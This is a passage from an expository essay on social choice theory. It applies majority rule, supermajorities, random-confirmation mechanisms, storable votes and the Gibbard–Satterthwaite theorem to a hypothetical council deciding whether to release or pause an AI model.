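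They must also show that the lottery is never an equilibrium outcome. Any nominated member affects the odds, so it wants to vote honestly, and every member wants to nominate others who vote for the option it prefers. The only possible gap is a member, such as member 3, who wants a pause but votes for release and is nominated by nobody. But members 4 and 5 must each nominate two members and have only one real ally, so each would rather give its spare nomination to member 3 than to someone who votes for a pause. Once member 3 is nominated, its vote counts, and it switches to a pause. Members 1, 2 and 3 then do best by nominating one another, which produces a bloc.

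The drawback is that an innocent mistake can now do harm. Suppose that all five members vote honestly, but member 1 nominates members 2 and 4 because it wrongly thinks that member 4 wants a pause. No bloc forms, and if everyone else nominates as many allies as possible, supporters of a pause receive seven of the ten nominations, so the model has a 30% chance of release. An ordinary vote with the same honest ballots would certainly have produced a pause. Bloc formation protects the council against members who vote insincerely, but it requires members to know who their allies are.

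### Random confirmation

The other mechanism involves no nominations. Kirneva and Nuñez call it majority voting with random confirmations, and in *Designing binary social decisions* they describe it as "random checks". It has two stages.

All the members first vote at the same time, and the council publishes the result. A random draw then picks $p+1$ members, three on the council, and puts them in a random order. Each in turn says yes or no to the winning option. The first yes confirms it and ends the procedure. If all three say no, a lottery decides, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. After a vote of four to one for release, for instance, a pause would have a one-in-five chance. (The council can publish only the totals, without saying who voted for what, and the results still hold.)

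Because the procedure has stages, Kirneva and Nuñez use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires members' strategies to form an equilibrium from every stage onward. This excludes empty threats, since members must be willing to do what they planned when the time comes.

Drawing three members matters because only two members of the council want release, so any three include someone who wants a pause. If a pause wins the vote, it is therefore always confirmed. If each member drawn says yes whenever it likes the result, the first confirms the pause 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. But if release wins the vote, the draw may pick members 1, 2 and 3, who will all refuse to confirm it.

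Now suppose that all five members vote for release. Refusing to confirm is useless after a unanimous vote, because the lottery would give release a 100% chance. If member 1 switches to a pause, release wins by four votes to one and the second stage matters:

- There are ten ways to draw three members out of five. Nine include member 4 or 5, who confirms release.
- In the remaining one, the draw picks members 1, 2 and 3. The last of them prefers a one-in-five chance of a pause to none and says no, and the two before it have the same reason to refuse.
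- The chance of a pause is therefore $\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{50}$, or 2%.

Before the switch, the chance of a pause was zero, so member 1 does better by voting honestly. The unanimous vote for release is therefore no longer an equilibrium. If member 2 also switches, the chance rises to 4%, because the lottery would give a pause two chances in five. If member 3 switches too, a pause wins the vote and is certain. At every step, a member who wants a pause gains by voting for it.

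Kirneva and Nuñez extend the mechanism to members who do not know each other's preferences, to abstention and to supermajority rules.

Kirneva and Nuñez point out that a roll call would also work if everyone must vote. Suppose members vote one after another. The votes already cast for a pause, plus the members still to vote who want one, total three at the start. Each member who wants a pause can keep this total from falling by voting for it, and members who want release cannot reduce it. A pause therefore wins in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Kirneva and Nuñez claim that random confirmation is faster. A roll call takes between $p+1$ and $2p+1$ steps, while random confirmation needs one joint vote and often only one or two confirmations.

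For a council of five, random confirmation saves very little time over a roll call, and a roll call needs no lottery. But in a roll call every member votes openly, which invites the same pressure to please others that makes the ordinary vote unreliable. Random confirmation reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a member that votes to please the developer may also hesitate to say no aloud when it is drawn.

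### How strong the incentive is

An equilibrium analysis asks only whether a member gains by switching, not how much. Kirneva and Nuñez give the one-in-five lottery in their example but not the overall chance of a pause, which follows from the rules by simple arithmetic. If exactly $p+1$ members want a pause and everyone votes for release, a lone member who switches under random confirmation obtains a pause with probability

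$$\frac{1}{\binom{2p+1}{p+1}} \times \frac{1}{2p+1}.$$

The first factor is the chance that the draw picks exactly the members who want a pause, and it shrinks very fast as the body grows. Under bloc formation, some member who wants a pause can always obtain at least one chance in $np$:

| Members | Members who want a pause | Random confirmation | Bloc formation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 3 |
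| 5 | 3 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 21 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 in 1,134 | 1 in 36 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 in 96,525 | 1 in 105 |

Under random confirmation, members of a larger majority have a stronger incentive to switch their votes, because the draw is more likely to pick only people who object. If four of the council's five members wanted a pause, one member switching alone would give the pause an 8% chance. If all five wanted it, the chance would be 20%. But on a body of fifteen in which twelve wanted a pause, it would be only 1 in 195.

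These numbers measure how much temptation each design can withstand. On the council, member 1 votes honestly under random confirmation unless voting for release would gain it more than a fiftieth of the value of a pause. That is a real improvement on the ordinary vote, where slight doubt about the others gave member 1 only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of changing the result. But on a body of fifteen with a bare majority, the chance is only 1 in 96,525, and almost any favour from the developer would outweigh it.

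The redesign also matters less when members are unsure how the others will vote. Suppose that on the larger body each of the other fourteen members had a 15% chance of voting for a pause. They would split evenly about once in 530 votes, and the chance of breaking that tie would give the remaining member a far stronger reason to vote honestly than the lottery would. Random confirmation is most useful to a small council whose members are nearly certain how the others will vote.

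### Whether people would follow the reasoning

The 2023 paper offers no experimental evidence for either mechanism. Kirneva and Nuñez say that measuring the gains over ordinary voting needs further research. They plan experiments on games in which members decide whether to take part, and cite a 2023 manuscript on the subject written with Dimitrios Xefteris.

Experiments with other multi-stage mechanisms give some reason for caution. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a well-known design by Moore and Repullo with buyers and sellers in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. In a substantial number of cases, the design failed to make people tell the truth, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. The theory behind such designs requires people to predict what others will do at later stages, as does random confirmation.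 But random confirmation is less demanding, because the last member drawn only has to compare a small chance of a pause with no chance at all.

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, reports a result by Aghion, Fudenberg and others that multi-stage mechanisms acquire bad equilibria when members are even slightly unsure of the facts. This theoretical objection carries less weight here because the result applies only to rules that are not Maskin monotonic, and majority rule between two options is monotonic.

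### Whether a council would draw lots over a model

Both mechanisms depend on the threat of a lottery. If members 1, 2 and 3 had just refused to confirm the release of a frontier model, the rules would require the council to draw lots, with an 80% chance of release. Its members might well look for another way to decide, and if they expect to, the threat loses its force.

In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) studied which rules can be implemented when members cannot commit not to renegotiate. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain the theory, members replace an outcome only with one that none of them likes less. The lottery would survive this kind of renegotiation if a pause and release were the only options, because members 4 and 5 would not give up their 80% chance of release for a pause, and the other three would not agree to a certain release.

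A majority that overrides the rules is a greater danger. Members 1, 2 and 3 could insist that three refusals out of five settle the matter and that the model must be paused. This gives the right result in the case at hand. But the lottery works only because its odds depend on how members voted, and if everyone expects the override, a pause has the same 10% chance after a unanimous vote for release as after a vote of four to one. Member 1 then gains nothing by voting honestly, so the unanimous vote for release is an equilibrium again, and the model is released nine times in ten. Going back to the original vote instead of drawing lots would be worse still, since release would then always win.

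A compromise can cause a similar problem. Suppose that after three refusals all five members would rather release the model to a few users than draw lots, and that they would agree on this whatever the tally. Member 1 then has a reason to vote for a pause, because its vote makes the compromise possible. Members 2 and 3 have no such reason, because a second vote for a pause would change nothing. A four-to-one vote for release is then an equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom illustrate the general point with an example in which the same procedure succeeds or fails depending on what the members would agree to instead.

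The person running the procedure may also be tempted to depart from it, even under Maskin's own mechanism. If all the sheets list five supporters of release and member 1 alone objects, the rules require a pause, although the chair has learned only that one member is against release. Maskin and Sjostrom observe that a planner in this position may want to abandon the rules.

Kirneva and Nuñez have a good reply, which is that the lottery never takes place in equilibrium. The majority's option wins the vote, someone confirms it, and nobody draws lots. The council does not have to like the lottery. Its members only have to believe that it would happen, and a designer could make it more believable by having an outside official carry it out automatically. (A body with an even number of members is an exception. If it splits equally, a draw with even odds is the only equilibrium outcome under bloc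 formation.)

The reply assumes that members make no mistakes. Random confirmation removes the incentive to join a wrong unanimous vote, but it does little to correct ordinary errors. Suppose the council has its actual preferences, each member votes for its own preference 85% of the time, as in the earlier calculation based on the Nuremberg experiment, and everyone is honest at the confirmation stage. The council would then face a real lottery about 3% of the time. The chance of the right result would rise only from 71% to 72%, because a draw that includes member 4 or 5 confirms a mistaken vote for release.

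## The view that a bare majority is the wrong rule for releasing AI

The ordinary vote and its redesigned versions are all meant to achieve majority rule. Critics of majority rule think a council could achieve it perfectly and still decide badly. Some reject neutrality, May's requirement that the rule treat release and a pause alike, because a wrongful release may do far more harm than a wrongful pause. Others object that majority rule ignores how strongly members feel, or that its result depends on who has a seat.

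### When one mistake is worse than the other

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone could then copy them and run the model on their own computers, and nobody could recall the copies if the model turned out to be dangerous. But if the council paused a safe model, it could end the pause at its next meeting.

Let $s$ be the probability that the model is safe, given everything the council knows. Let $L$ be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and $G$ the gain forgone by pausing a safe one. The expected loss is $(1-s)L$ from release and $sG$ from a pause, so release is better when

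$$sG > (1-s)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If $L$ is four times $G$, the threshold is 80%, so a model with a 75% chance of being safe should not be released. With $G = 1$, the expected loss is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ from releasing it and $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$ from pausing.

The size of $G$ depends on how long the pause lasts, since the model can still come out later. Suppose that a safe model would bring benefits worth 10 a month and a dangerous one would do damage worth 120. A three-month pause forgoes 30, which gives the 80% threshold. A pause of a year forgoes 120, and the threshold falls to 50%. (Both figures assume that the pause is long enough for testers to find the danger. Otherwise it only postpones the loss.)

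$L$ varies too. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can limit the damage by withdrawing it, although this cannot undo an attack already carried out with the model's help. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so the case for a high bar is stronger for them than for most other releases.

### From a probability to a number of votes

The 80% threshold applies to the probability that the model is safe, not to the share of members who must vote for release. Suppose all five members have seen the same evidence, agree on $L$ and $G$, and vote as the formula recommends. If the model is 75% likely to be safe, nobody votes for release, and if it is 85% likely to be safe, everybody does. Every quota from one vote to five gives the right result, because the members have already allowed for the unequal losses in their votes.

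The quota matters if each vote reports only a member's own judgement of whether the model is safe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give a formula for the best rule in that case. Suppose that the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone votes, and that each member is right with probability $r$, independently of the others. A vote for release multiplies the odds that the model is safe by $r/(1-r)$, and a vote for a pause divides them by the same amount. With $k$ votes for release out of five, the odds are

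$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{2k-5},$$

and release is worthwhile if they exceed $L/G$, which is four in the example.

| How often each member is right | Chance the model is safe after 3 votes for release | After 4 votes | After 5 votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 88% | 5 |
| 70% | 70% | 93% | 99% | 4 |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 |

The same 80% threshold calls for unanimity among poor judges but only a bare majority of very good ones.

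Panels of AI models provide some evidence for setting the quota according to how serious each kind of error is. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject items such as computer programs and solutions to mathematical problems, and varied the penalty for a wrong approval relative to a wrong rejection. Choosing the quota to suit those penalties, instead of always using a majority, cut average losses by about 13%. Also accounting for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes increased the reduction to about 16%. The best quota rose when wrong approvals were penalized more and fell when they were penalized less, so the result supports matching the quota to the stakes, which doesn't always mean raising it.

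Supermajorities have another justification when members do not bear the losses their votes can cause. A developer and its customers get much of the gain from a release, while a dangerous model can harm people who have no vote. Members who do not bear those losses may vote for release even when the probability that the model is safe is far below 80%, and a higher quota makes it harder for them to impose the risk on everyone else.

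### What a high bar costs

Opponents of a high bar reply that $G$ may not be small. If a model would speed up the search for a treatment, people may die while the council waits, and the developer loses revenue. If the gain forgone were twice the possible loss, the threshold would be one third, and by the same argument a pause would need a special majority.

A high threshold also lets small groups block a release. If release needs four votes out of five, any two members can stop it. A competing developer with a seat might gain from the delay and would need only one ally. *The Calculus of Consent*, a 1962 book by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, treats the choice of how many votes to require as a trade-off. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, explain that as more members have to agree, fewer people suffer from decisions they oppose,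 but reaching agreement takes more time and resources. Under unanimity every member's consent is essential, so each can hold out for concessions. *Voting Squared* (2015) also lists gridlock among the ways remedies such as supermajority rule can go wrong.

Hoffer and Niederjohn tested the trade-off with 17 groups of five people over nine rounds. Each group first decided how many votes, from one to five, it would need to reach a decision. It then chose a point on a grid, and members earned more the closer the point was to their own target. Every vote the proposer collected cost the group a fee. The average quota participants asked for rose from 2.18, when votes were expensive and being outvoted cost little, to 3.66, when votes were cheap and being outvoted cost a lot. No group ever chose unanimity, and groups earned most under rules that required few votes.

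The earnings are weak evidence against a high bar for releasing AI, because groups tended to choose strict rules in the rounds where members stood to lose the most from being outvoted, and those rounds would have paid less under any rule. The experiment also involved no irreversible decisions. Participants did adjust the quota to the stakes. A council could do the same by requiring four votes to publish a model's weights but only three to offer it as a service that the developer can switch off.

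### How much members care

Suppose that members 1, 2 and 3 would each gain 1 from a pause, while members 4 and 5 would each gain 5 from release. The pause wins by three votes to two and produces a total gain of 3, although release would have produced 10. (Adding gains together assumes that they are comparable between members, as sums of money are.)

Requiring four votes for release would not help members 4 and 5. A supermajority rule protects a minority with strong feelings only if that minority wants the status quo, and it gives the same protection to a minority that hardly cares. Objections based on how strongly members feel can therefore support release as easily as caution.

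A single vote cannot measure how strongly members feel, because any member could claim to care a great deal. A council that decides about many models can discourage such exaggeration by letting members give up influence over one decision to gain it over another. Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, proposed this for committees that meet regularly. Each member receives one vote per meeting and may cast it or save it for later. Casella proved that the scheme raises members' expected gains in a committee of two. There are counterexamples for larger committees, but the analysis suggests that the gains should persist if the committee is large enough, preferences are not too polarized or enough meetings lie ahead.

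Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, studied a simpler version for a known list of proposals. Each voter has one ordinary vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any one of them. Suppose that the council must decide about two models, that members 1, 2 and 3 want to pause both, and that members 4 and 5 want to release both. A bonus vote counts as much as an ordinary one, and all the members use it where they have most at stake:

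| | Gain to each of members 1, 2 and 3 from a pause | Gain to each of members 4 and 5 from release | Ordinary vote | With bonus votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 5 | pause, 3–2 | release, 4–3 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | pause, 3–2 | pause, 6–2 |

The total gain rises from 12 to 19, because each side wins the decision that matters more to it.

This example is unusually favourable. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) gives a condition under which a suitably chosen bonus vote raises expected gains in a committee with an odd number of members. For five members and two decisions, the larger of a member's two stakes must on average be more than 1.2 times the member's typical stake. If stakes are equally likely to take any value up to some maximum, the ratio is about 1.33, so the condition holds.

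The benefits may still be modest. Casella and Gelman measure both systems by how far they beat a coin toss, and find that with stakes spread evenly in this way, the best version of the bonus vote for a large electorate improves on majority voting by 6%. If nearly half the voters regarded each issue as very important, the best bonus vote would be worth only half an ordinary one, because voters who used it would give up influence over other issues they cared about almost as much. A council that reviewed only frontier models might be in that position.

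Bonus votes seem easy enough to use. In Casella's laboratory experiment, participants often missed the best strategy, but they mostly used the bonus vote on what mattered most to them and earned very close to what theory predicted. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) applied a similar scheme to survey data on four California ballot proposals and found that minorities sometimes won and total welfare rose.

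All these voting models assume that members know their own stakes but not each other's. If members 1, 2 and 3 knew that their opponents would spend both bonus votes on model A, they could spend two of their own on it and win by five votes to four. They would still win on model B by four to two. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman explain in *Minorities and storable votes* that a lasting minority can win now and then by saving its votes, but the majority can usually outvote it.

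A council that meets repeatedly has the further problem of not knowing which models are coming. A member that has used up its stored votes by March has only its regular vote when a more dangerous model arrives in April. Casella found that a chair who controls the order of a known agenda gains little from it. But a developer that decides which models to submit, and when, has much more scope to manipulate the vote, and might submit an alarming but harmless model first so that its opponents use up their stored votes.

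*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes another proposal for repeated decisions, which gives a member who has been on the winning side $s$ times a weight of $1/(1+s)$. After one pause, members 1, 2 and 3 would have half a vote each, or 1.5 in total, and members 4 and 5 would have one vote each, or 2 in total, so the second model would be released. This is a reasonable way for friends to take turns choosing where to go, which is the paper's own example, but the fact that its supporters lost the last vote is a poor reason to release a dangerous model.

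### Who has a seat

Suppose the council adds seats for a second developer and an investor, both of whom want release. Majority rule now prescribes release by four votes to three, even though no member has changed its mind and the evidence about the model is the same. May's theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that members are treated equally but doesn't determine who they should be.

A supermajority rule makes it harder to win approval for a release by adding supporters to the council, but easier to block one by adding opponents. If release needed 80% of the votes, its supporters would have to add ten seats to overcome the three original opponents, giving them twelve votes out of fifteen. But if all five original members wanted release, two new opponents could stop it, because five out of seven is only 71%.

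Weighted votes raise the same question, since giving members 4 and 5 two votes each has the same effect as adding two allies. A member's share of the votes can also understate its power. Suppose the developer has three votes and the other four members have one each, so that four votes out of seven decide. The developer holds 43% of the votes but loses only if everyone else opposes it. It gets its way in 15 of the 16 ways the others can vote, compared with 11 of 16 when all votes are equal.

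Accuracy is a better reason for unequal weights. Under Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's formula, a member that is right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times the weight of one that is right 70% of the time. To use this formula, the council would need a reliable record of its members' past judgements, which a new council would not have.

The council could instead require a majority of industry members and a majority of the other stakeholders to support a release. On the enlarged council, the four industry members vote for release and the three stakeholders vote against it, so the model stays off the market. Adding industry seats would not change this result. However, members may argue about who belongs in which group, since the business customer could plausibly sit with the stakeholders. Two of the three stakeholders could also block a release that the other five members support. If the council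 pauses whenever the groups disagree, either group can veto a release, and if it releases the model when they disagree, either can veto a pause.

Under all these rules, no voter can gain by voting dishonestly. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) restates a 1991 result that covers them. If a yes-or-no decision can go either way, a strategy-proof rule amounts to a list of winning coalitions, which are groups whose support is enough for a "yes". The only requirement is that a winning coalition still wins when others join it. Quotas, weighted votes and separate majorities all meet this requirement, so a designer has to choose among them on other grounds.

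### Deciding by a published standard

A council could avoid voting on individual models by publishing a safety standard and releasing whatever meets it. AI laboratories' own frameworks largely work this way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may then deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An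 internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Under a published standard, developers know in advance what they must show, and adding a seat to the council cannot change a test result. The standard can also reflect unequal losses by requiring more evidence before an irreversible release.

But somebody still has to judge whether a model's help is "meaningful" and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to the company's leaders. If an outside council decided instead, its members could disagree about whether a model met the standard, so they would need a voting rule. They would also have to vote on the standard itself. That vote might be less partisan than one about a particular model, because members would not yet know whose model would fail, although a developer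 may have a good idea of what its nearly finished model can do.

### Implementing a supermajority rule

A council that chooses a supermajority rule can still end up in a wrong equilibrium. Suppose release needs four of five votes and only members 4 and 5 want it, so the rule prescribes a pause. If all five members vote for release, no single member can change the outcome by switching, because four votes for release would remain. The unanimous vote is therefore an equilibrium.

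Maskin's theorem guarantees that some procedure can fully implement the four-vote rule. The rule is monotonic, and it meets the no-veto-power condition because an option that four members rank first always wins. (Unanimity does not meet the condition, since one member can stop a release that the other four want.)

Kirneva and Nuñez offer a more practical procedure. They adapt random confirmation so that the number of members drawn to confirm the winner depends on which option won. If change requires $p+k$ votes, the procedure draws $p+k$ members when the status quo wins and $p+2-k$ when change wins. For the council, $p$ and $k$ are both 2, so it draws four members if a pause wins and two if release wins.

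With these numbers, someone will always confirm the right result. When a pause is right, at most three members want release, so any four members include someone who wants a pause. When release is right, at most one member wants a pause, so any two members include someone who wants release. A wrong result may go unconfirmed, because the draw may pick only members who object to it.

Consider the unanimous vote for release again. If member 1 switches to a pause, release still wins by four votes to one. There are ten ways to draw two members, and in three of them both come from members 1, 2 and 3 and refuse to confirm. The lottery then gives a pause one chance in five, so the overall chance of a pause is

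$$\frac{3}{10} \times \frac{1}{5} = 6\%.$$

That is three times the chance under the majority-rule version. If member 2 switches too, release falls short of four votes and a pause is certain. The incentive is weaker when only two members want a pause, because the draw must pick exactly those two. A member who switches alone then gets only a 2% chance of a pause.

The procedure also protects against a wrongful pause. If four members want release but all five vote for a pause, a release supporter who switches alone gives release a 4% chance. (Kirneva and Nuñez describe the unanimity rule with the two numbers of confirmers reversed. By their formula, a council of five would draw one member if release won and all five if a pause won.)

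They leave weighted majority rules to future work. A council with unequal votes could still use a roll call, which works whatever the weights.

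## When there are more than two options

A real release decision usually involves more than two options. The council could pause, give the model to a few chosen users first, offer it to everyone through the developer's own servers with safeguards, or publish the weights. With two options, majority rule always picks a winner and no member can gain by voting dishonestly, but neither is guaranteed with three or more.

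### Majorities that run in a circle

The natural way to extend majority rule is to pick the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed this in 1785, also showed that such an option may not exist. Suppose that three members rank release, a pause and a staged release, in which only selected users get the model at first:

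| Member | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | release | staged | pause |
| Evaluator | staged | pause | release |
| Consumer group | pause | release | staged |

The consumer group might rank a staged release last because it gives favoured companies a head start while everybody shares the risk. Two of the three members prefer release to a staged release, two prefer a staged release to a pause, and two prefer a pause to release. Each option loses a majority vote to another, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

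The full council can have the same problem. If the business customer shares the developer's ranking and the university laboratory shares the evaluator's, release beats a staged release by three votes to two, a staged release beats a pause by four to one, and a pause beats release by three to two. Three members still prefer a pause to release, as they did when those were the only options, but a pause is no longer the clear majority choice because it loses to a staged release.

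If each member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a council of five would have a cycle about 7% of the time (540 of the 7,776 possible profiles). Real preferences are less random. Dasgupta and Maskin say in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (2020) that evidence from places where voters have long ranked candidates, such as Australia and Ireland, suggests that Condorcet winners nearly always exist. But voters there can often place candidates on a familiar political spectrum, and a council weighing new kinds of release may have no similar spectrum to use.

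### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, members may have reason to vote dishonestly. The most familiar voting rule is plurality, under which each member votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, shows that with two options plurality is the same thing as majority rule. With three they can give different results. Suppose that the council has these preferences, and that release wins any tie:

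| Members | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (evaluator, laboratory) | pause | staged | release |
| 3 (consumer group) | staged | pause | release |
| 4 and 5 (developer, customer) | release | staged | pause |

If everyone votes honestly, release and a pause get two votes each, a staged release gets one, and release wins the tie. Release is the worst result for the consumer group. If the group votes for a pause instead, the pause wins by three votes to two, so the group gains by misreporting its preference.

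A staged release is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the other options by three votes to two in a head-to-head vote. But when all the options are on the ballot together, it gets one vote if the consumer group votes honestly and none if it doesn't. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that after a vote like this, nobody can tell how popular the abandoned option was.

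The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that changing the voting rule will not solve the problem. It applies to any rule that chooses among three or more options, always picks exactly one, leaves nothing to chance and allows members to hold any ranking. At least one of the following must then be true:

- One particular member always gets its favourite option.
- Some option can never win, whatever the members' rankings.
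- In some situation, a member can get a better result by misreporting its ranking.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard derived this result from a more general theorem about games, so redesigning the ballot does not help either.

The proof shows that if nobody can ever gain by lying and every option can win, there must be a dictator.

1. *The rule must be monotonic.* Suppose that a pause wins, and that the evaluator then changes its ranking without moving a pause behind anything. Could a staged release now win? If the evaluator originally preferred a staged release, it could have gained by submitting the new ranking dishonestly. If it originally preferred a pause, it still does, and it could now gain by submitting the old ranking. Either way somebody can gain by lying, so the pause must still win. (*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) gives the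 exact equivalence: nobody can gain by lying and every option can win if and only if the rule is monotonic and picks any option that everyone ranks first.)
2. *The whole council is decisive.* Call a group decisive if an option cannot win when everyone in the group prefers the same alternative to it. Suppose that all five members preferred a staged release to a pause but the pause won. Let everyone move those two options to the top, with the staged release first. The pause has fallen behind nothing, so it must still win, although everyone now ranks a staged release first. That is impossible.
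3. *Any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one.* Split the group into two parts, A and B. Give A the developer's ranking from the cycle, B the evaluator's, and everyone outside the group the consumer group's. All of A and B prefer a staged release to a pause, so the pause cannot win. If release wins, it does so although only A prefers it to a pause. Monotonicity then lets A rule out a pause whenever it prefers release, and similar steps extend this power to every pair of options. If a staged release wins, the same argument makes B decisive, because only B prefers it to release.

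Repeating the third step eventually leaves a decisive group with one member, who is a dictator. The step relies on a three-way cycle, so the theorem does not apply to two options.

Chances to gain by lying may be common enough to matter. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) prove in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or almost never picks one of the three options. The difficulty of computing a useful lie, which Conitzer and Walsh discuss as a possible barrier, cannot protect a small council, because with three options each member has only five false rankings to try.

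A designer could also use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, found that a strategy-proof rule must then count only one member's vote, allow only two options to win, or choose by lottery among rules of these two kinds. The council could, for example, draw two of the three options at random and take a majority vote between them. Nobody would gain by lying, but a third of the time the draw would leave out a staged release even if all five members ranked it first.

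### Why full implementation fails too

A designer might give up strategy-proofness and ask only that every Nash equilibrium produce the right result. By Maskin's theorem, this is possible only if the social choice rule is monotonic. Condorcet rules, which pick the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, are not monotonic.

In the cycle among the developer, the evaluator and the consumer group, suppose that the rule picks release. The developer then moves a pause above a staged release in its ranking but keeps release first, so a monotonic rule must still pick release. But a pause now beats a staged release, because the developer and the consumer group both prefer it. A pause also still beats release, so it is the Condorcet winner and the rule must pick it instead.

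Picking another option in the cycle leads to the same contradiction:

| Option the rule picks in the cycle | Member that changes its ranking | New ranking | New Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| release | developer | release, pause, staged | pause |
| staged | evaluator | staged, release, pause | release |
| pause | consumer group | pause, staged, release | staged |

The argument works for the full council if the two members who share a ranking change it together. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (Yonta Mekuko, Moyouwou and colleagues, 2021) proves that it holds for three or more options and three or more members, except when there are exactly four members.

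No procedure can therefore fully implement a Condorcet rule in Nash equilibrium if members may hold any ranking. Other rules that always pick a single option do no better. Amorós (2008), in *Unequivocal Majority and Maskin-Monotonicity*, notes that such a rule must be dictatorial if it is monotonic and never picks an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it.

### How large a majority would be enough

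A rule can escape this result by allowing more than one option to count as right. Amorós asked how many members must share a first choice to guarantee that a monotonic rule picks that option and no other. With $n$ members and $m$ options, the smallest possible number is

$$n - \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{m} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For nine members and three options it is $9 - 2 = 7$.

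To see why six would not be enough, suppose that three of the nine members hold each of the rankings in the cycle, and that the rule allows release. Six members prefer a pause to release. If those six move a pause to the top of their rankings, release does not fall below any option it was ranked above, so the rule must still allow it. But six members now rank a pause first, so if six were enough, the rule would have to pick a pause alone. The rule therefore cannot allow release, and the same argument rules out the other two options, which leaves the rule with nothing to pick.

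The required majority grows with the number of options:

| Members | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Amorós also gives a monotonic rule that achieves this minimum. It excludes only options that lose to some rival by at least the required number of votes, so it can be very permissive. If six of nine members rank a pause first and release last, and the other three rank release first, the rule allows both. Full implementation would then require an equilibrium in which the council releases the model against the wishes of six members.

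Amorós cites a 1979 result by Joseph Greenberg that these same majorities are the smallest for which cycles cannot occur. With three options, the council of five would avoid cycles if replacing one option with another required four votes. A council with several options therefore has a reason to require a supermajority even if a wrongful release is no worse than a wrongful pause. But several options may remain unbeaten, and the council still needs a way to choose among them.

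Mezzetti and Renou's *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (2009) describes a procedure that chooses by lottery and can implement the top-cycle rule. This rule picks the smallest group of options, each of which beats every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option in the group. In the three-way cycle, the group contains all three options.

Mezzetti and Renou avoid the contradiction by treating the group of options as a unit. When the developer changes its ranking, release does not fall behind any other option, but a staged release falls behind a pause. Their weaker version of monotonicity applies only when no option in the group falls behind any other option, so it does not apply here, and the rule can switch to a pause alone.

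Mezzetti and Renou's procedure is suitable for three or more members who are never indifferent between options, but it uses the integer game that critics of Maskin's mechanism dislike. Its lottery is also harder to defend than Kirneva and Nuñez's, which never takes place in equilibrium. If the council has a majority cycle and all five members report it truthfully, Mezzetti and Renou's procedure does draw lots among release, a staged release and a pause.

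### When the options lie on one scale

All these negative results assume that members may hold any ranking. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on an order from least to most cautious (release, staged release, pause), and that each member likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. With three options, this means only that nobody ranks a staged release last.

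A Condorcet winner then always exists when the number of members is odd. If the five members' favourites are ordered from least to most cautious, the winner is the one in the middle. At least three members have a favourite that is at least as cautious as this option, and they all prefer it to any less cautious one. By the same reasoning, it also beats any more cautious option.

The council can find this option by asking each member for its favourite and choosing the median. In the plurality example, the favourites in order are release, release, staged, pause, pause, so a staged release wins. The procedure is also strategy-proof. For example, the developer wants a less cautious result, but it already names the least cautious option. Naming any other option could only move the median towards caution.

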